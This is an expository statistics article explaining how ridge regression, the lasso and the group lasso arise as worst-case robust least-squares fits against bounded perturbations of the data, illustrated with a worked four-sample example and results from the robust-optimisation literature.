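# Regularised linear regression as worst-case robust estimation: how lasso, ridge and group lasso arise from constrained adversaries

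## Penalised least squares and worst-case estimation

Linear regression predicts a response as a weighted sum of features. The statistician chooses the weights, called coefficients, using a sample of cases in which both the features and the response are known. Regularised linear regression adds to the fitting error a penalty that grows with the size of the coefficients. Ridge regression, the lasso and the group lasso are the best-known versions, and they differ in how they measure that size. All three can also be derived without assuming a penalty. An imagined adversary may alter the data, or the probability distribution behind them, within a stated limit, and the statistician chooses the coefficients that minimise the worst-case error. For suitable limits, working out the worst-case error produces the penalty.

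### Least squares and its penalties

Take n samples and d features. Let X be the matrix with one row per sample and one column per feature, y the vector of responses and β the vector of coefficients. The prediction for a sample with features x is βᵀx, the sum of the products of coefficient and feature. Least squares chooses the β that minimises the mean squared error

(1/n)‖y − Xβ‖₂²,

where ‖v‖₂² means the sum of the squared entries of v. If no column of X is a combination of the others, the minimiser is unique and equals (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

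A data set of four samples and two features is small enough to work by hand:

| X₁ | X₂ | Response Y | Least-squares prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| −1 | 1 | −5 | −3 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | −3 | −5 | 2 |

The two feature columns are orthogonal and their squares average one, so each least-squares coefficient is the average of the response times the feature. That average is (7 + 1 + 5 + 3)/4 = 4 for the first feature and (7 − 1 − 5 + 3)/4 = 1 for the second, so β = (4, 1). The mean squared error is 4. The responses equal 4X₁ + X₂ + 2X₁X₂ exactly, so all the remaining error comes from the 2X₁X₂ term, which no linear rule can reproduce. The features and responses each average zero, so a constant term is unnecessary.

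These four rows suit least squares unusually well because the two features are uncorrelated. Features in real data are often correlated, which makes the fit unstable. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, measure this instability by the expected squared distance between the fitted and the true coefficients. If the responses follow a true linear rule plus independent noise of variance σ², this expected squared distance is σ² times the sum of the reciprocals of the eigenvalues of XᵀX. For two features scaled to columns of unit length, that sum is 2 when they are uncorrelated and about 100 when their correlation is 0.99. Least squares may then give one feature a huge positive coefficient and the other a huge negative one, since the two almost cancel in the predictions. A related problem arises when d exceeds n, because XᵀX then has no inverse and infinitely many β reach the same smallest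 error. This easily happens when predicting the class of a tumour from gene-expression measurements, an application that motivated Jacob, Obozinski and Vert (2009), in *Group Lasso with Overlap and Graph Lasso*.

The remedy of Hoerl and Kennard was to add a positive constant k to the diagonal of XᵀX before inverting it. This is the same as minimising the ridge objective

(1/n)‖y − Xβ‖₂² + λ‖β‖₂²

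with k = nλ. They proved that some positive k always brings the coefficients closer to the truth, in expected squared distance, than least squares does. As k rises from zero the variance of the coefficients falls at once, while the squared bias starts out flat. How large k may safely be depends on the unknown coefficients, so the theorem does not supply a value.

Ridge regression shrinks coefficients but rarely sets any to zero, and a model with fifty small coefficients is hard to interpret. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, wanted both stability and a short list of features. The lasso minimises

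(1/n)‖y − Xβ‖₂² + λ‖β‖₁,

where ‖β‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. Tibshirani first wrote it as least squares subject to a cap on that sum; the two forms give the same fits, with λ depending on the cap. On prostate cancer data with eight clinical measures, the lasso kept three of them: cancer volume, prostate weight and invasion of the seminal vesicles.

Sometimes the natural unit of choice is a block of features. A categorical variable such as blood group enters a regression as several yes-or-no columns, and the lasso may keep some of these and drop the rest, with a result that depends on how the analyst coded the categories. The group lasso, which Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, developed from a 1999 proposal by Bakin, minimises

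(1/n)‖y − Xβ‖₂² + λ Σ_g ‖β_g‖₂,

where β_g holds the coefficients of block g. Yuan and Lin also weight each block by the square root of its size. With one feature per block, the group lasso is the lasso.

On the four samples, ridge divides the coefficients (4, 1) by 1 + λ, so λ = 1/3 gives (3, 0.75). The lasso moves each coefficient towards zero by λ/2, stopping at zero, so λ = 2 gives (3, 0). The group lasso with both features in one block multiplies both coefficients by the same factor, about 0.76 at λ = 2, and sets both to zero once λ reaches 2√17, or about 8.2.

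Several worst-case derivations lead first to the square-root lasso, which minimises the root of the mean squared error plus λ‖β‖₁. Its fits are lasso fits with a different λ. If a lasso fit with weight λ has root mean squared error s > 0, it is also the square-root-lasso fit with weight λ/(2s). The fit (3, 0) above has mean squared error 6, so the square-root lasso produces it at λ = 2/(2√6), about 0.41. Because the conversion depends on the data, a budget that directly gives the penalty weight for one method must be converted using the data to give the weight for the other.

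### The worst-case problem

Suppose now that the entries of X may be wrong. Let U be the set of matrices that might be the correct one. The cautious statistician solves

minimise over β the maximum over X̃ in U of ‖y − X̃β‖₂.

U is the uncertainty set, and the adversary's budget is the number that sets its size. The statistician must commit to β before the adversary picks the worst X̃ for that β. With a budget of zero, U contains only X, and the problem is ordinary least squares. Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, contrast the pessimistic worst-case problem with total least squares, an older method for errors in the features, which optimistically looks for the change to X that minimises the error.

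Such an adversary leads to a penalty on the coefficients because large coefficients magnify its changes to the features. An error of 0.1 in the first feature of a sample moves the prediction by 0.4 under β = (4, 1), by 0.3 under (3, 0), and not at all when the first coefficient is zero. The coefficients do not magnify changes to the responses. If the adversary may add to y any vector of length at most r, the worst-case length of the residual vector rises by exactly r for every β, so the best β does not change. Bertsimas and Copenhaver therefore absorb uncertainty about y into the measure of error and study changes to X alone.

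A different adversary leaves the recorded numbers as they are and disputes what they represent. The sample defines an empirical distribution, which gives each of the n cases probability 1/n. The adversary may replace it by any distribution P in an uncertainty set 𝒫, and the problem becomes

minimise over β the maximum over P in 𝒫 of E_P[(Y − βᵀX)²],

where X and Y now stand for the features and response of one randomly drawn case, and E_P for the average under P. This adversary has moves that the first one lacks. Changing the entries of a matrix always leaves n cases of equal weight. A change of distribution can also reweight cases, or split one into several. In the four-sample example, the adversary might claim that at features (1, 1) the response is 5 or 9 with equal probability, where the data show 7. The average response there is the same as before, but it has become less predictable.

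Both problems are older than their use in regression. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace optimisation against the worst parameter value to Soyster in 1973, and optimisation against the worst distribution to Scarf, who in 1958 asked how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. They note that the first approach can be too cautious for practical use, since it treats every admissible value alike and attends only to the worst. The second still assumes the worst, though only about the probabilities. (Their term for a set of distributions is "ambiguity set".)

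### Squared error and second moments

The maximum over distributions looks forbidding, because a distribution has infinitely many degrees of freedom. Squared error removes nearly all of them. Expanding the square and averaging term by term gives

E[(Y − βᵀX)²] = E[Y²] − 2βᵀE[XY] + βᵀE[XXᵀ]β.

The error of a linear rule thus depends on the distribution only through three objects: the second moment of the response, the vector of cross-moments E[XⱼY], and the matrix of second moments of the features. For the four samples E[Y²] = (49 + 1 + 25 + 9)/4 = 21, the cross-moments are (4, 1), and E[XXᵀ] is the identity matrix. The formula becomes

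21 − 2(4β₁ + β₂) + β₁² + β₂² = 4 + (β₁ − 4)² + (β₂ − 1)²,

which shows again that the minimum is 4, at β = (4, 1).

Kuhn and colleagues point out that very different distributions can share the same moments, and they count it as a drawback that uncertainty sets built from moments include implausible distributions along with plausible ones. This drawback matters less for a linear rule with squared error, because any two distributions that agree on the three moments give every linear rule the same expected error. The implausible distributions therefore do harm only if their moments are implausible too. The same is not true of non-linear rules, whose error can depend on the whole shape of the distribution.

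The formula also shows which of the adversary's moves can change the best β. Splitting the response 7 into 5 and 9 raises E[Y²] from 21 to 22 and changes nothing else in the formula, so the error of every linear rule rises by 1 and the best β is still (4, 1). Moving the cross-moments by a vector u adds −2βᵀu to the error, which depends on β. If the distribution of the features must stay as observed, the adversary can affect the error only through E[Y²] and the cross-moments, and only a change in the cross-moments can alter the fit.

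### Norms and dual norms

How much the adversary can gain from a term like −2βᵀu depends on the limit on u, which is usually stated as a norm bound. A norm measures the size of a vector. It is zero only for the zero vector, it doubles when the vector doubles, and the norm of a sum of two vectors is at most the sum of their norms. Most of what follows uses three norms. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value. For β = (3, −4), they are 7, 5 and 4.

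Let the adversary choose u to make the inner product uᵀβ as large as possible, subject to ‖u‖ ≤ 1. The set of permitted u is the unit ball of the norm, and the maximum is by definition the dual norm of β. For β = (3, −4) the results are these:

| Limit on u | Best u | Largest uᵀβ | Equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ‖u‖∞ ≤ 1 | (1, −1) | 7 | ‖β‖₁ |
| ‖u‖₂ ≤ 1 | (0.6, −0.8) | 5 | ‖β‖₂ |
| ‖u‖₁ ≤ 1 | (0, −1) | 4 | ‖β‖∞ |

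In each line, the adversary chooses u to maximise its inner product with β. Under an ℓ∞ limit, it can choose each entry of u independently, so it sets each to +1 or −1 to match the sign of its coefficient, and the maximum is the sum of the absolute coefficients. Under an ℓ2 limit, u has length at most 1, and the inner product is greatest when u points in the same direction as β. Under an ℓ1 limit, the absolute entries of u sum to at most 1, so the adversary does best by putting all the weight on the coefficient with the largest absolute value. So ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual. In general, ℓp is dual to ℓq when 1/p + 1/q = 1, a rule Bertsimas and Copenhaver use throughout.

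Changing the limit from 1 to ε multiplies the maximum by ε. The minus sign in −2βᵀu makes no difference because the ball contains −u whenever it contains u. The adversary's best gain is therefore 2ε times the dual norm of β, which is already a penalty whose weight is set by the budget ε. Capping the largest entry of u gives the ℓ1 penalty of the lasso. Capping the ℓ2 norm of each block of u separately at 1 gives Σ_g ‖β_g‖₂, the penalty of the group lasso, because the adversary can align each block with the matching block of β. Jacob and colleagues prove a version of this identity that also covers overlapping blocks.

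An ℓ2 limit produces the penalty ‖β‖₂, whereas ridge penalises its square. The two penalties give the same non-zero fits, but with different weights. A fit β̂ with weight λ on ‖β‖₂ is the ridge fit with weight λ/(2‖β̂‖₂). In the four-sample example, the penalty 2‖β‖₂ gives about (3.03, 0.76), and ridge gives the same fit with weight about 0.32. As with the square-root lasso, the conversion between weights depends on the data.

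### Three kinds of adversary

The earliest adversary in this literature changes the data matrix. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, bounded the unknown error in the data as a whole and obtained a form of Tikhonov regularisation, the family that includes ridge. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, gave each column of X its own budget c and obtained an ℓ1 penalty, a result now in textbooks such as Lu's *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026). A second adversary, used by Farnia and Tse (2016) in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, chooses among distributions whose cross-moments lie within ε of those in the data. A third can choose any distribution within a budget δ of the empirical one in Wasserstein distance, which is the least average cost of moving probability to turn one distribution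 into the other. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, derived the square-root lasso this way. Perturbing distributions instead of features let them use limit theorems about the empirical distribution to work out how large the budget should be, though they concede that the change may look cosmetic.

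## Bounded changes to the data matrix

### One budget for the whole matrix

El Ghaoui and Lebret gave their adversary a single budget for all the errors in the data. Let Δ be the matrix of changes, so that the features become X + Δ. Its Frobenius norm ‖Δ‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the adversary may choose any Δ with ‖Δ‖_F ≤ η, the worst case for fixed coefficients β is

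max ‖y − (X + Δ)β‖₂ = ‖y − Xβ‖₂ + η‖β‖₂.

To see why, write r for the residual vector y − Xβ. The changes turn r into r − Δβ, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the length of Δβ is at most ‖Δ‖_F‖β‖₂. The residual vector therefore cannot lengthen by more than η‖β‖₂. The adversary achieves exactly this with

Δ = −η rβᵀ/(‖r‖₂‖β‖₂),

which has Frobenius norm η and makes −Δβ point in the direction of r. Under this attack the features of a sample move in proportion to its residual, and features with large coefficients move furthest. El Ghaoui and Lebret let the same budget cover errors in the responses too. The penalty then becomes η√(‖β‖₂² + 1), because an error in y acts like an error in one more feature with coefficient −1.

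In *Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties*, Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues (1997) independently derived the penalty η‖β‖₂. They limited the spectral norm of Δ, the largest factor by which Δ can lengthen a vector. The spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, so their adversary has more matrices to choose from, but it can't do more damage because the attack above is the best under either limit.

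They also worked out how much ridge shrinkage a given budget implies. Unless it is zero or fits the responses exactly, the robust fit has the ridge form (XᵀX + kI)⁻¹Xᵀy, with

k = η‖r̂‖₂/‖β̂‖₂,

where β̂ is the fit and r̂ its residual vector. Both depend on k, so this is an equation to solve. It has at most one positive root, which a simple bisection search finds. The analyst thus states how wrong the features may be, and the data then determine k. In the four-sample example, a budget of η = 1 shrinks the least-squares coefficients (4, 1) to about (2.88, 0.72), which is the ridge fit with k ≈ 1.56.

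The robust fit differs from ridge when η is large or small. Once η reaches ‖Xᵀy‖₂/‖y‖₂, about 1.80 in the example, every robust coefficient is zero, whereas the ridge coefficients only approach zero as k grows. If some β fits the responses exactly, the robust fit remains exact for small enough η, but the ridge fit is not exact for any positive k.

### One budget for each column

Errors in different features often have separate causes. One column may come from a worn instrument and another from a careless survey, and an error in the first does not use up any allowance for the second. Xu and colleagues therefore limit each column separately. The adversary may add to column j any vector δⱼ of length at most c, whatever it does to the other columns. They prove that for every β

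max ‖y − (X + Δ)β‖₂ = ‖y − Xβ‖₂ + c‖β‖₁.

The proof has two halves. After the changes the residual vector is r − Σⱼ βⱼδⱼ. By the triangle inequality,

‖r − Σⱼ βⱼδⱼ‖₂ ≤ ‖r‖₂ + Σⱼ |βⱼ|‖δⱼ‖₂ ≤ ‖r‖₂ + c Σⱼ |βⱼ|,

so no permitted attack does more damage than the right-hand side of the theorem.

It remains to find an attack that does this much. Let u = r/‖r‖₂ be the vector of length one in the direction of the residual, or any vector of length one if the residual is zero. The adversary sets

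δⱼ = −c sign(βⱼ) u

for every column. Each δⱼ has length c, or zero if βⱼ is zero, so the attack is within budget. Each product −βⱼδⱼ equals c|βⱼ|u, and the residual vector becomes r + c‖β‖₁u. Both terms point along u, so their lengths add up to ‖r‖₂ + c‖β‖₁. The upper bound is therefore the exact maximum for every β, and the two sides have the same minimiser. If the columns have different budgets cⱼ, the same argument gives the penalty Σⱼ cⱼ|βⱼ|.

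Take c = 1 in the four-sample example. Each column has length 2, so this is a large budget. The least-squares residuals are (2, −2, −2, 2), with norm 4, and u is (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5). Both coefficients are positive, so the adversary subtracts u from both columns:

| X₁, X₂ as recorded | X₁, X₂ after the attack | Response | Prediction 4X₁ + X₂ | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 7 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
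| 1, −1 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1 | 5.5 | −4.5 |
| −1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 | −5 | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 | −3 | −7.5 | 4.5 |

Every residual grows from 2 to 4.5 in absolute value, and the norm rises from 4 to 9. This matches the theorem, since 4 + 1 × (4 + 1) = 9.

The robust fit gives up some accuracy on the recorded data to reduce this exposure. With β₂ = 0 and β₁ between 0 and 4, the worst-case norm is √(20 + 4(4 − β₁)²) + β₁, which is smallest where (4 − β₁)² = 5/3, at β₁ ≈ 2.709. Raising β₂ from zero would reduce the residual norm at a rate of only 0.77 per unit but increase the penalty at a rate of 1, so β₂ stays at zero. The robust fit is therefore about (2.709, 0), with worst-case norm 5.16 + 2.71 = 7.87.

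The next table compares three fits under both adversaries, each with a budget of 1:

| Fit | Residual norm, data as recorded | Worst case, each column moves by at most 1 | Worst case, Frobenius norm at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, (4, 1) | 4.00 | 9.00 | 8.12 |
| Robust to column changes, (2.709, 0) | 5.16 | 7.87 | 7.87 |
| Robust to whole-matrix changes, (2.88, 0.72) | 4.62 | 8.22 | 7.59 |

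Each robust fit is the best of the three against the adversary it was built for, and both do better than least squares against either adversary. In every row of the table, the column adversary does at least as much damage as the Frobenius adversary, because any matrix with Frobenius norm at most 1 also has columns of length at most 1.

### Other ways to limit the changes

Bertsimas and Copenhaver state a theorem that contains both results. Let g be the norm that measures the residuals and h any norm on the coefficients. The induced norm of Δ is the largest value of g(Δβ)/h(β), in other words the most that Δ can change the predictions per unit of coefficient size. If the adversary may choose any Δ whose induced norm is at most η, then

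max g(y − (X + Δ)β) = g(y − Xβ) + ηh(β).

The proof follows the same two steps. The triangle inequality and the definition of the induced norm give the upper bound. The attack Δ = −η rvᵀ/g(r) reaches this bound, where v is a vector of dual norm one with vᵀβ = h(β).

With g = h = ℓ2, the induced norm is the spectral norm, and the penalty is that of Chandrasekaran and colleagues. With g = ℓ2 and h = ℓ1, the induced norm is the length of the longest column of Δ, because a weighted sum of columns cannot be longer than the longest column when the weights' absolute values add up to one. Capping this norm is the same as giving every column the budget c. The group lasso penalty Σ_g ‖β_g‖₂ is also a norm, so it also corresponds to an adversary, who may separately change each block of columns by any matrix of spectral norm at most η. For example, the yes-or-no columns that encode a blood group would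 share one budget.

By the theorem, every norm has a corresponding adversary, so an analyst can always work backwards from a preferred penalty to an uncertainty set that yields it. The derivation supports the penalty only when the set describes errors that could plausibly occur in the data at hand. Bertsimas and Copenhaver anticipate the objection that the ℓ1 penalty arises only because the chosen set is based on the ℓ1 norm. They show that the column budget also follows from a condition that does not involve the ℓ1 norm: for every β of length at most one, the changes may move the vector of predictions by at most c times the number of non-zero coefficients.

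Xu and colleagues also generalise the result by letting the column budgets depend on one another. Suppose the adversary must keep some norm of the list of column lengths (‖δ₁‖₂, …, ‖δ_d‖₂) to at most η, and that this norm does not depend on the order or signs of the entries, as is true of the ℓp norms. The penalty is then η times the dual norm of β. Capping the longest column at η gives the penalty η‖β‖₁, and capping the Frobenius norm (the root of the sum of squared column lengths) at η gives η‖β‖₂.

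Xu (2009), in *Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, considers an adversary who may corrupt only t of the d columns, each by at most c. This adversary picks the columns with the largest coefficients, so the penalty is c times the sum of the t largest absolute coefficients. This is the lasso penalty when t = d and c‖β‖∞ when t = 1. In the example with c = 1, the fit for t = 1 is about (2.85, 1). Only the larger coefficient shrinks, because the adversary never corrupts the other column. A smaller t makes the worst case less pessimistic, but the fit may keep features that the lasso would drop.

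An adversary may also have two budgets at once. Suppose it can add one matrix whose columns have length at most c and another whose Frobenius norm is at most η. It aligns both with the residual, and the damage adds up:

‖y − Xβ‖₂ + c‖β‖₁ + η‖β‖₂.

This is a form of the elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties. Bertsimas and Copenhaver interpret c as the allowance for errors specific to a feature and η as the allowance for errors anywhere in the table. (Their formula caps individual entries of the first matrix, but the ℓ1 penalty requires a cap on the length of each column.) The two budgets add up because both attacks can push in the same direction. This would not hold with a separate limit on each row of the matrix, and the worst case would no longer be the original error plus a penalty, as the next section explains.

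### The lasso weight that matches a budget

Minimising ‖y − Xβ‖₂ + c‖β‖₁ is the square-root lasso with weight c/√n. The conditions for a minimum show why its fits are also lasso fits. Let Xⱼ be column j. When r̂ is not zero, β̂ minimises the robust objective if

Xⱼᵀr̂ = c‖r̂‖₂ sign(β̂ⱼ) for every non-zero coefficient, and |Xⱼᵀr̂| ≤ c‖r̂‖₂ for every zero coefficient.

For the lasso objective (1/n)‖y − Xβ‖₂² + λ‖β‖₁ the conditions are the same with nλ/2 in place of c‖r̂‖₂. Both objectives are convex, so these conditions are sufficient as well as necessary. The robust fit is therefore also the lasso fit with

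λ = 2c‖r̂‖₂/n.

In the example, λ = 2 × 1 × 5.16/4 ≈ 2.58. Moving each coefficient towards zero by λ/2 ≈ 1.29 turns (4, 1) into (2.71, 0), as expected.

Suppose every response in the example doubles, as it would after a change of units. With c still equal to 1, the robust coefficients and the residual both double, and the matching λ rises from 2.58 to 5.16. The budget c can stay the same because it is measured in the units of the features. Someone who knows how accurately the instruments measure the features can therefore roughly estimate c without looking at the responses, but could not choose a suitable λ this way, because λ also depends on how well the features predict the response.

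One might hope to obtain the lasso directly by letting the adversary maximise the squared error. But squaring the worst-case norm does not change which β minimises it. The square is

‖r‖₂² + 2c‖r‖₂‖β‖₁ + c²‖β‖₁²,

where the middle term multiplies the ℓ1 norm by the length of the residual. Replacing that length by its fitted value and dropping the last term gives the lasso with the λ above. Bertsimas and Copenhaver note that the exact squared-error objectives do have uncertainty sets of their own, but more complicated ones.

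### Why some coefficients are zero

The usual explanation of sparsity in the lasso is that a feature enters the model only if it reduces the error by more than its coefficient adds to the penalty. Xu and colleagues instead explain sparsity through the adversary. They prove that the robust problem has a solution without a given set of features if some permitted change to those features makes them irrelevant, meaning that the statistician would not use them even if the adversary made no further changes to them.

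In the example, the first feature passes this test. With no features in the model, the residual is y, and the component of X₁ along y has length 16/9.17, or about 1.75, so a change of length 1 cannot remove it. The second feature fails because, once the first has coefficient 2.709, the component of X₂ along the remaining residual has length 0.77. The adversary can subtract that component within its budget, and the rest of X₂ cannot reduce the residual.

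Xu and colleagues also show that useless features can sometimes be identified before fitting. Suppose we keep some features and project another column onto the span of the kept columns and y. If the projection has length at most the budget c, every robust solution gives that column a zero coefficient. For X₂, with X₁ kept, the projection has length 4/√20 ≈ 0.89, so any larger budget excludes X₂. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since in this example the coefficient of X₂ is zero for every budget down to about 0.82.

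Robustness alone does not set coefficients to zero. The adversary with a single Frobenius budget shrinks the coefficients in the example to (2.88, 0.72), and neither vanishes. With separate budgets, the adversary perturbs the second column at full strength even when β₂ is tiny, so moving β₂ away from zero immediately adds c per unit to the penalty. With a shared budget, perturbing a column with a tiny coefficient leaves less for a column with a large one. The adversary therefore perturbs the second column very little when β₂ is tiny, and moving β₂ slightly away from zero adds almost nothing to the penalty.

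The argument makes no assumption about how the responses arose. A zero coefficient means a change within the budget could hide the feature's usefulness in this sample. The feature may still influence the response, as X₂ does in the example.

### Sparse fits are unstable

An algorithm protected against errors in the features can still be sensitive to other changes in the data. *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2012) studies the effect of deleting one sample. An algorithm has uniform stability κ if, for every data set of n samples, deleting any one sample changes the prediction error on any new case by at most κ. If κ shrinks fast enough as n grows, the training error is a reliable guide to the error on new cases. For ridge regression with bounded data, κ is of order 1/n, but for the lasso it does not shrink as n grows.

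Xu's thesis proves this for any algorithm that is sparse in a weak sense and meets some mild conditions, such as indifference to the order of the features. Weak sparsity means that when two columns are identical, at least one optimal fit uses only one of them. The proof builds a data set with tied solutions. For example, duplicating both columns of the four-sample example gives four features, X₁, X₂ and their copies. With c = 1, the fits (2.709, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2.709, 0) are equally good. Suppose a fifth sample has features (0, 0, 1, 0) and response 0. The first fit predicts it perfectly and remains optimal, while the second misses by 2.709. If the fifth sample is then deleted, the algorithm may return the second fit, which raises the error on that sample from 0 to 2.709.

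The same construction works with any number of samples. In general, κ is at least as large as the worst error the algorithm can make with half the features on a case whose response is zero. This bound does not apply to ridge, which has a unique solution that divides the weight equally between identical columns. Adding the fifth sample shifts that division somewhat, but adding one sample to many would hardly shift it.

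This is consistent with the robustness of the lasso, which guarantees only a ceiling on the residual norm when the columns are slightly wrong. In the example with duplicates, both fits have the same ceiling of 7.87. The guarantee does not cover which of several equally good sets of features the algorithm selects, or what happens at a new case where the duplicates differ. The theorem is therefore a reason for caution in interpreting the selected features as causes of the response, especially when some features are nearly copies of each other.

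The theorem is less worrying for prediction. Uniform stability takes the worst case over all data sets, and the proof needs only one bad data set, with exact ties, for each n. It does not show how often real data come close to this. Good prediction also does not require uniform stability. Xu and colleagues prove that the prediction error of the lasso converges to that of the best linear rule when the samples come independently from a bounded distribution with a density and c/√n tends to zero slowly enough. Their proof uses the fact that the adversary can produce a smoothed version of the sample, which approaches the true distribution as n grows, so a fit that does well in the worst case must eventually do well on the true distribution.

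An analyst who needs stability can also average the lasso fits from many random subsets of k samples. Xu notes that this multiplies the stability bound for k samples by k/n, so the bound tends to zero as n grows with k fixed. The theorem then implies that the average loses the sparsity of the individual fits.

### Coordinated attacks and ordinary errors

The attack in the proof moves every column along the same vector, the residual of the chosen fit, with signs that match the coefficients. Ordinary measurement error is unlikely to follow this pattern. With n samples, a random error of length c in a column typically has a component of only about c/√n along the residual, or c/100 for 10,000 samples. Errors in different columns may also partly cancel, whereas the adversary's changes all add up.

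A fit that prepares for such an attack can do worse when it does not come. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, distinguish two ways of treating an uncertain matrix: minimise the average error over a probability distribution, or minimise the largest error over a set. A fit that is best by one criterion need not be best by the other. According to *Robust Least Squares Methods Under Bounded Data Uncertainties* (2013), worst-case methods usually give unsatisfactory results on average. The example shows a mild case of this. Suppose the errors in the entries of X are independent, with mean zero and variance 1/4, so that the expected squared length of the error in each column is 1. The root of the expected squared residual norm is then 5.74 for least squares and 5.83 for the robust fit. Least squares is slightly better, although its worst case is 9 against 7.87. (Noise with mean zero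 leads to a different penalty, which a later section derives.)

The bound also covers every milder pattern of error. If each column of the correct matrix is within distance 1 of the recorded column, the residual norm of the robust fit on the correct data is at most 7.87, whether the errors are random, systematic or malicious, so the analyst needs no probability model for them. This guarantee matters most when the errors share a cause. Suppose the response depends on temperature, the data do not include temperature, and the instruments that record the features drift with it. The residuals and the errors in several columns then follow the same pattern, so the attack in the proof is no longer far-fetched.

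The reply supports the guarantee, but it does not show that the robust fit is the best choice when errors are mild. That depends on what the analyst knows about the errors. If the analyst has good reason to believe they are independent, the robust fit protects against coordinated errors that are very unlikely, and a smaller c, or a limit on how many columns can be wrong at once, would suit the data better.

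## When changes to the data do not amount to a penalty

In every exact result so far, the adversary could use its full budget to lengthen the residual vector without changing its direction. Many natural limits on the changes do not allow this. For example, if an instrument rounds to the nearest unit, each entry in its column may be wrong by up to half a unit, regardless of the errors in the other entries. Under such a limit, the worst-case error is generally not the recorded error plus a penalty.

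### Losses and budgets that do not match

Bertsimas and Copenhaver determine exactly when the equality holds for a large family of problems. The statistician measures the residuals by their ℓp norm, and the adversary may choose any matrix of changes Δ whose entries, treated as one vector, have ℓq norm at most η. Setting q = 2 gives the Frobenius budget, and q = ∞ caps each entry separately. For fixed β, the adversary can add to the residual vector r any vector u with ‖u‖_q ≤ η‖β‖_q*, where 1/q + 1/q* = 1, and it chooses u to maximise ‖r + u‖_p.

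By the triangle inequality, ‖r + u‖_p is at most ‖r‖_p + ‖u‖_p. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, the adversary reaches the largest value of this bound only if u points along r and has the greatest ℓp norm that the budget permits. When p = q, every u that uses up the budget has the same ℓp norm, so the adversary can choose the one that points along r. Otherwise, the permitted vectors with the greatest ℓp norm are those whose entries all have the same absolute value if p < q, or those with a single non-zero entry if p > q. Unless r has the same form, no u meets both conditions, and the adversary must balance the size of u against its alignment with r.

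The discrepancy factor D(p, q) measures how far the two norms can disagree. It is the largest ℓp norm of a vector with n entries whose ℓq norm is one, and it equals n^(1/p − 1/q) if p ≤ q and 1 otherwise. A vector of four ones, for instance, has ℓ∞ norm 1 and ℓ2 norm 2, so D(2, ∞) = 2 when n = 4. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, Bertsimas and Copenhaver prove that

‖r‖_p + (η/D(q, p))‖β‖_q* ≤ worst case ≤ ‖r‖_p + ηD(p, q)‖β‖_q*.

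The lower bound comes from an attack along r, scaled down to fit the budget. When p = q, both factors are 1 and the bounds are equal. When p ≠ q, the upper bound is exact only if r lies on one of finitely many lines through the origin, which real residuals almost never do. The lower bound cannot be raised, because the worst case comes arbitrarily close to it for some residual vectors.

The upper bound is also exact for all data when p = 1 or p = ∞. When p = 1, the loss is the sum of absolute errors, so any change that enlarges every residual counts in full, whatever its direction. When p = ∞, only the largest error matters, so the adversary applies the whole budget to that sample. So a budget of this kind amounts to a penalty for all data only when p is 1, q or ∞. Similarly, budgets on the singular values of Δ, such as the spectral norm, give a penalty on ‖β‖₂ for all data only when p is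 1, 2 or ∞.

### A limit on every entry

Suppose that each entry of X may be wrong by at most δ and that the statistician uses the ℓ2 norm, as in least squares. Then D(2, ∞) = √n and D(∞, 2) = 1, so

‖r‖₂ + δ‖β‖₁ ≤ worst case ≤ ‖r‖₂ + √n δ‖β‖₁.

The robust problem lies between two square-root-lasso problems whose penalty weights differ by a factor of √n, which is 100 for 10,000 samples. Bertsimas and Copenhaver stress that the budget therefore no longer determines a penalty weight.

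The worst case itself is easy to calculate. In each row the adversary moves every entry by δ, with the signs that enlarge the residual. Each |rᵢ| grows to |rᵢ| + δ‖β‖₁, and the worst-case norm is the root of the sum of the squares of these numbers. In the four-sample example with δ = 0.5, the exact value compares with its bounds as follows:

| Fit | Residual norm | Lower bound | Exact worst case | Upper bound |
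|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 4.00 | 6.50 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| (3, 0) | 4.90 | 6.40 | 7.55 | 7.90 |
| (2.5, 0) | 5.39 | 6.64 | 7.60 | 7.89 |

At the least-squares fit (4, 1), all four residuals have absolute value 2, so the upper bound is exact. The best attack there moves every entry by exactly 0.5, as the column adversary with c = 1 did against the same fit. At (3, 0), the absolute residuals are 4, 2, 2 and 0. The column adversary would concentrate its changes on the first sample, but a limit on every entry prevents this. The robust fit under the per-entry limit is (3, 0), compared with (2.709, 0) for the column adversary.

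Although the bounds can be far apart, the worst case usually lies near the upper one. It approaches the lower bound only when one sample accounts for nearly all the error. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, their mean absolute value is about 0.80 times their root mean square, so the adversary adds at least about 80 per cent of what the upper bound allows.

### Fits that no penalty reproduces

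The robust fits trace one path as the budget varies, and the penalised fits trace another as the weight varies. Bertsimas and Copenhaver state that the two paths may have no point in common. In that case, no robust fit is also a penalised fit, so changing the weight cannot close the gap as it can for the square-root lasso, where each fit is also a lasso fit with some other weight.

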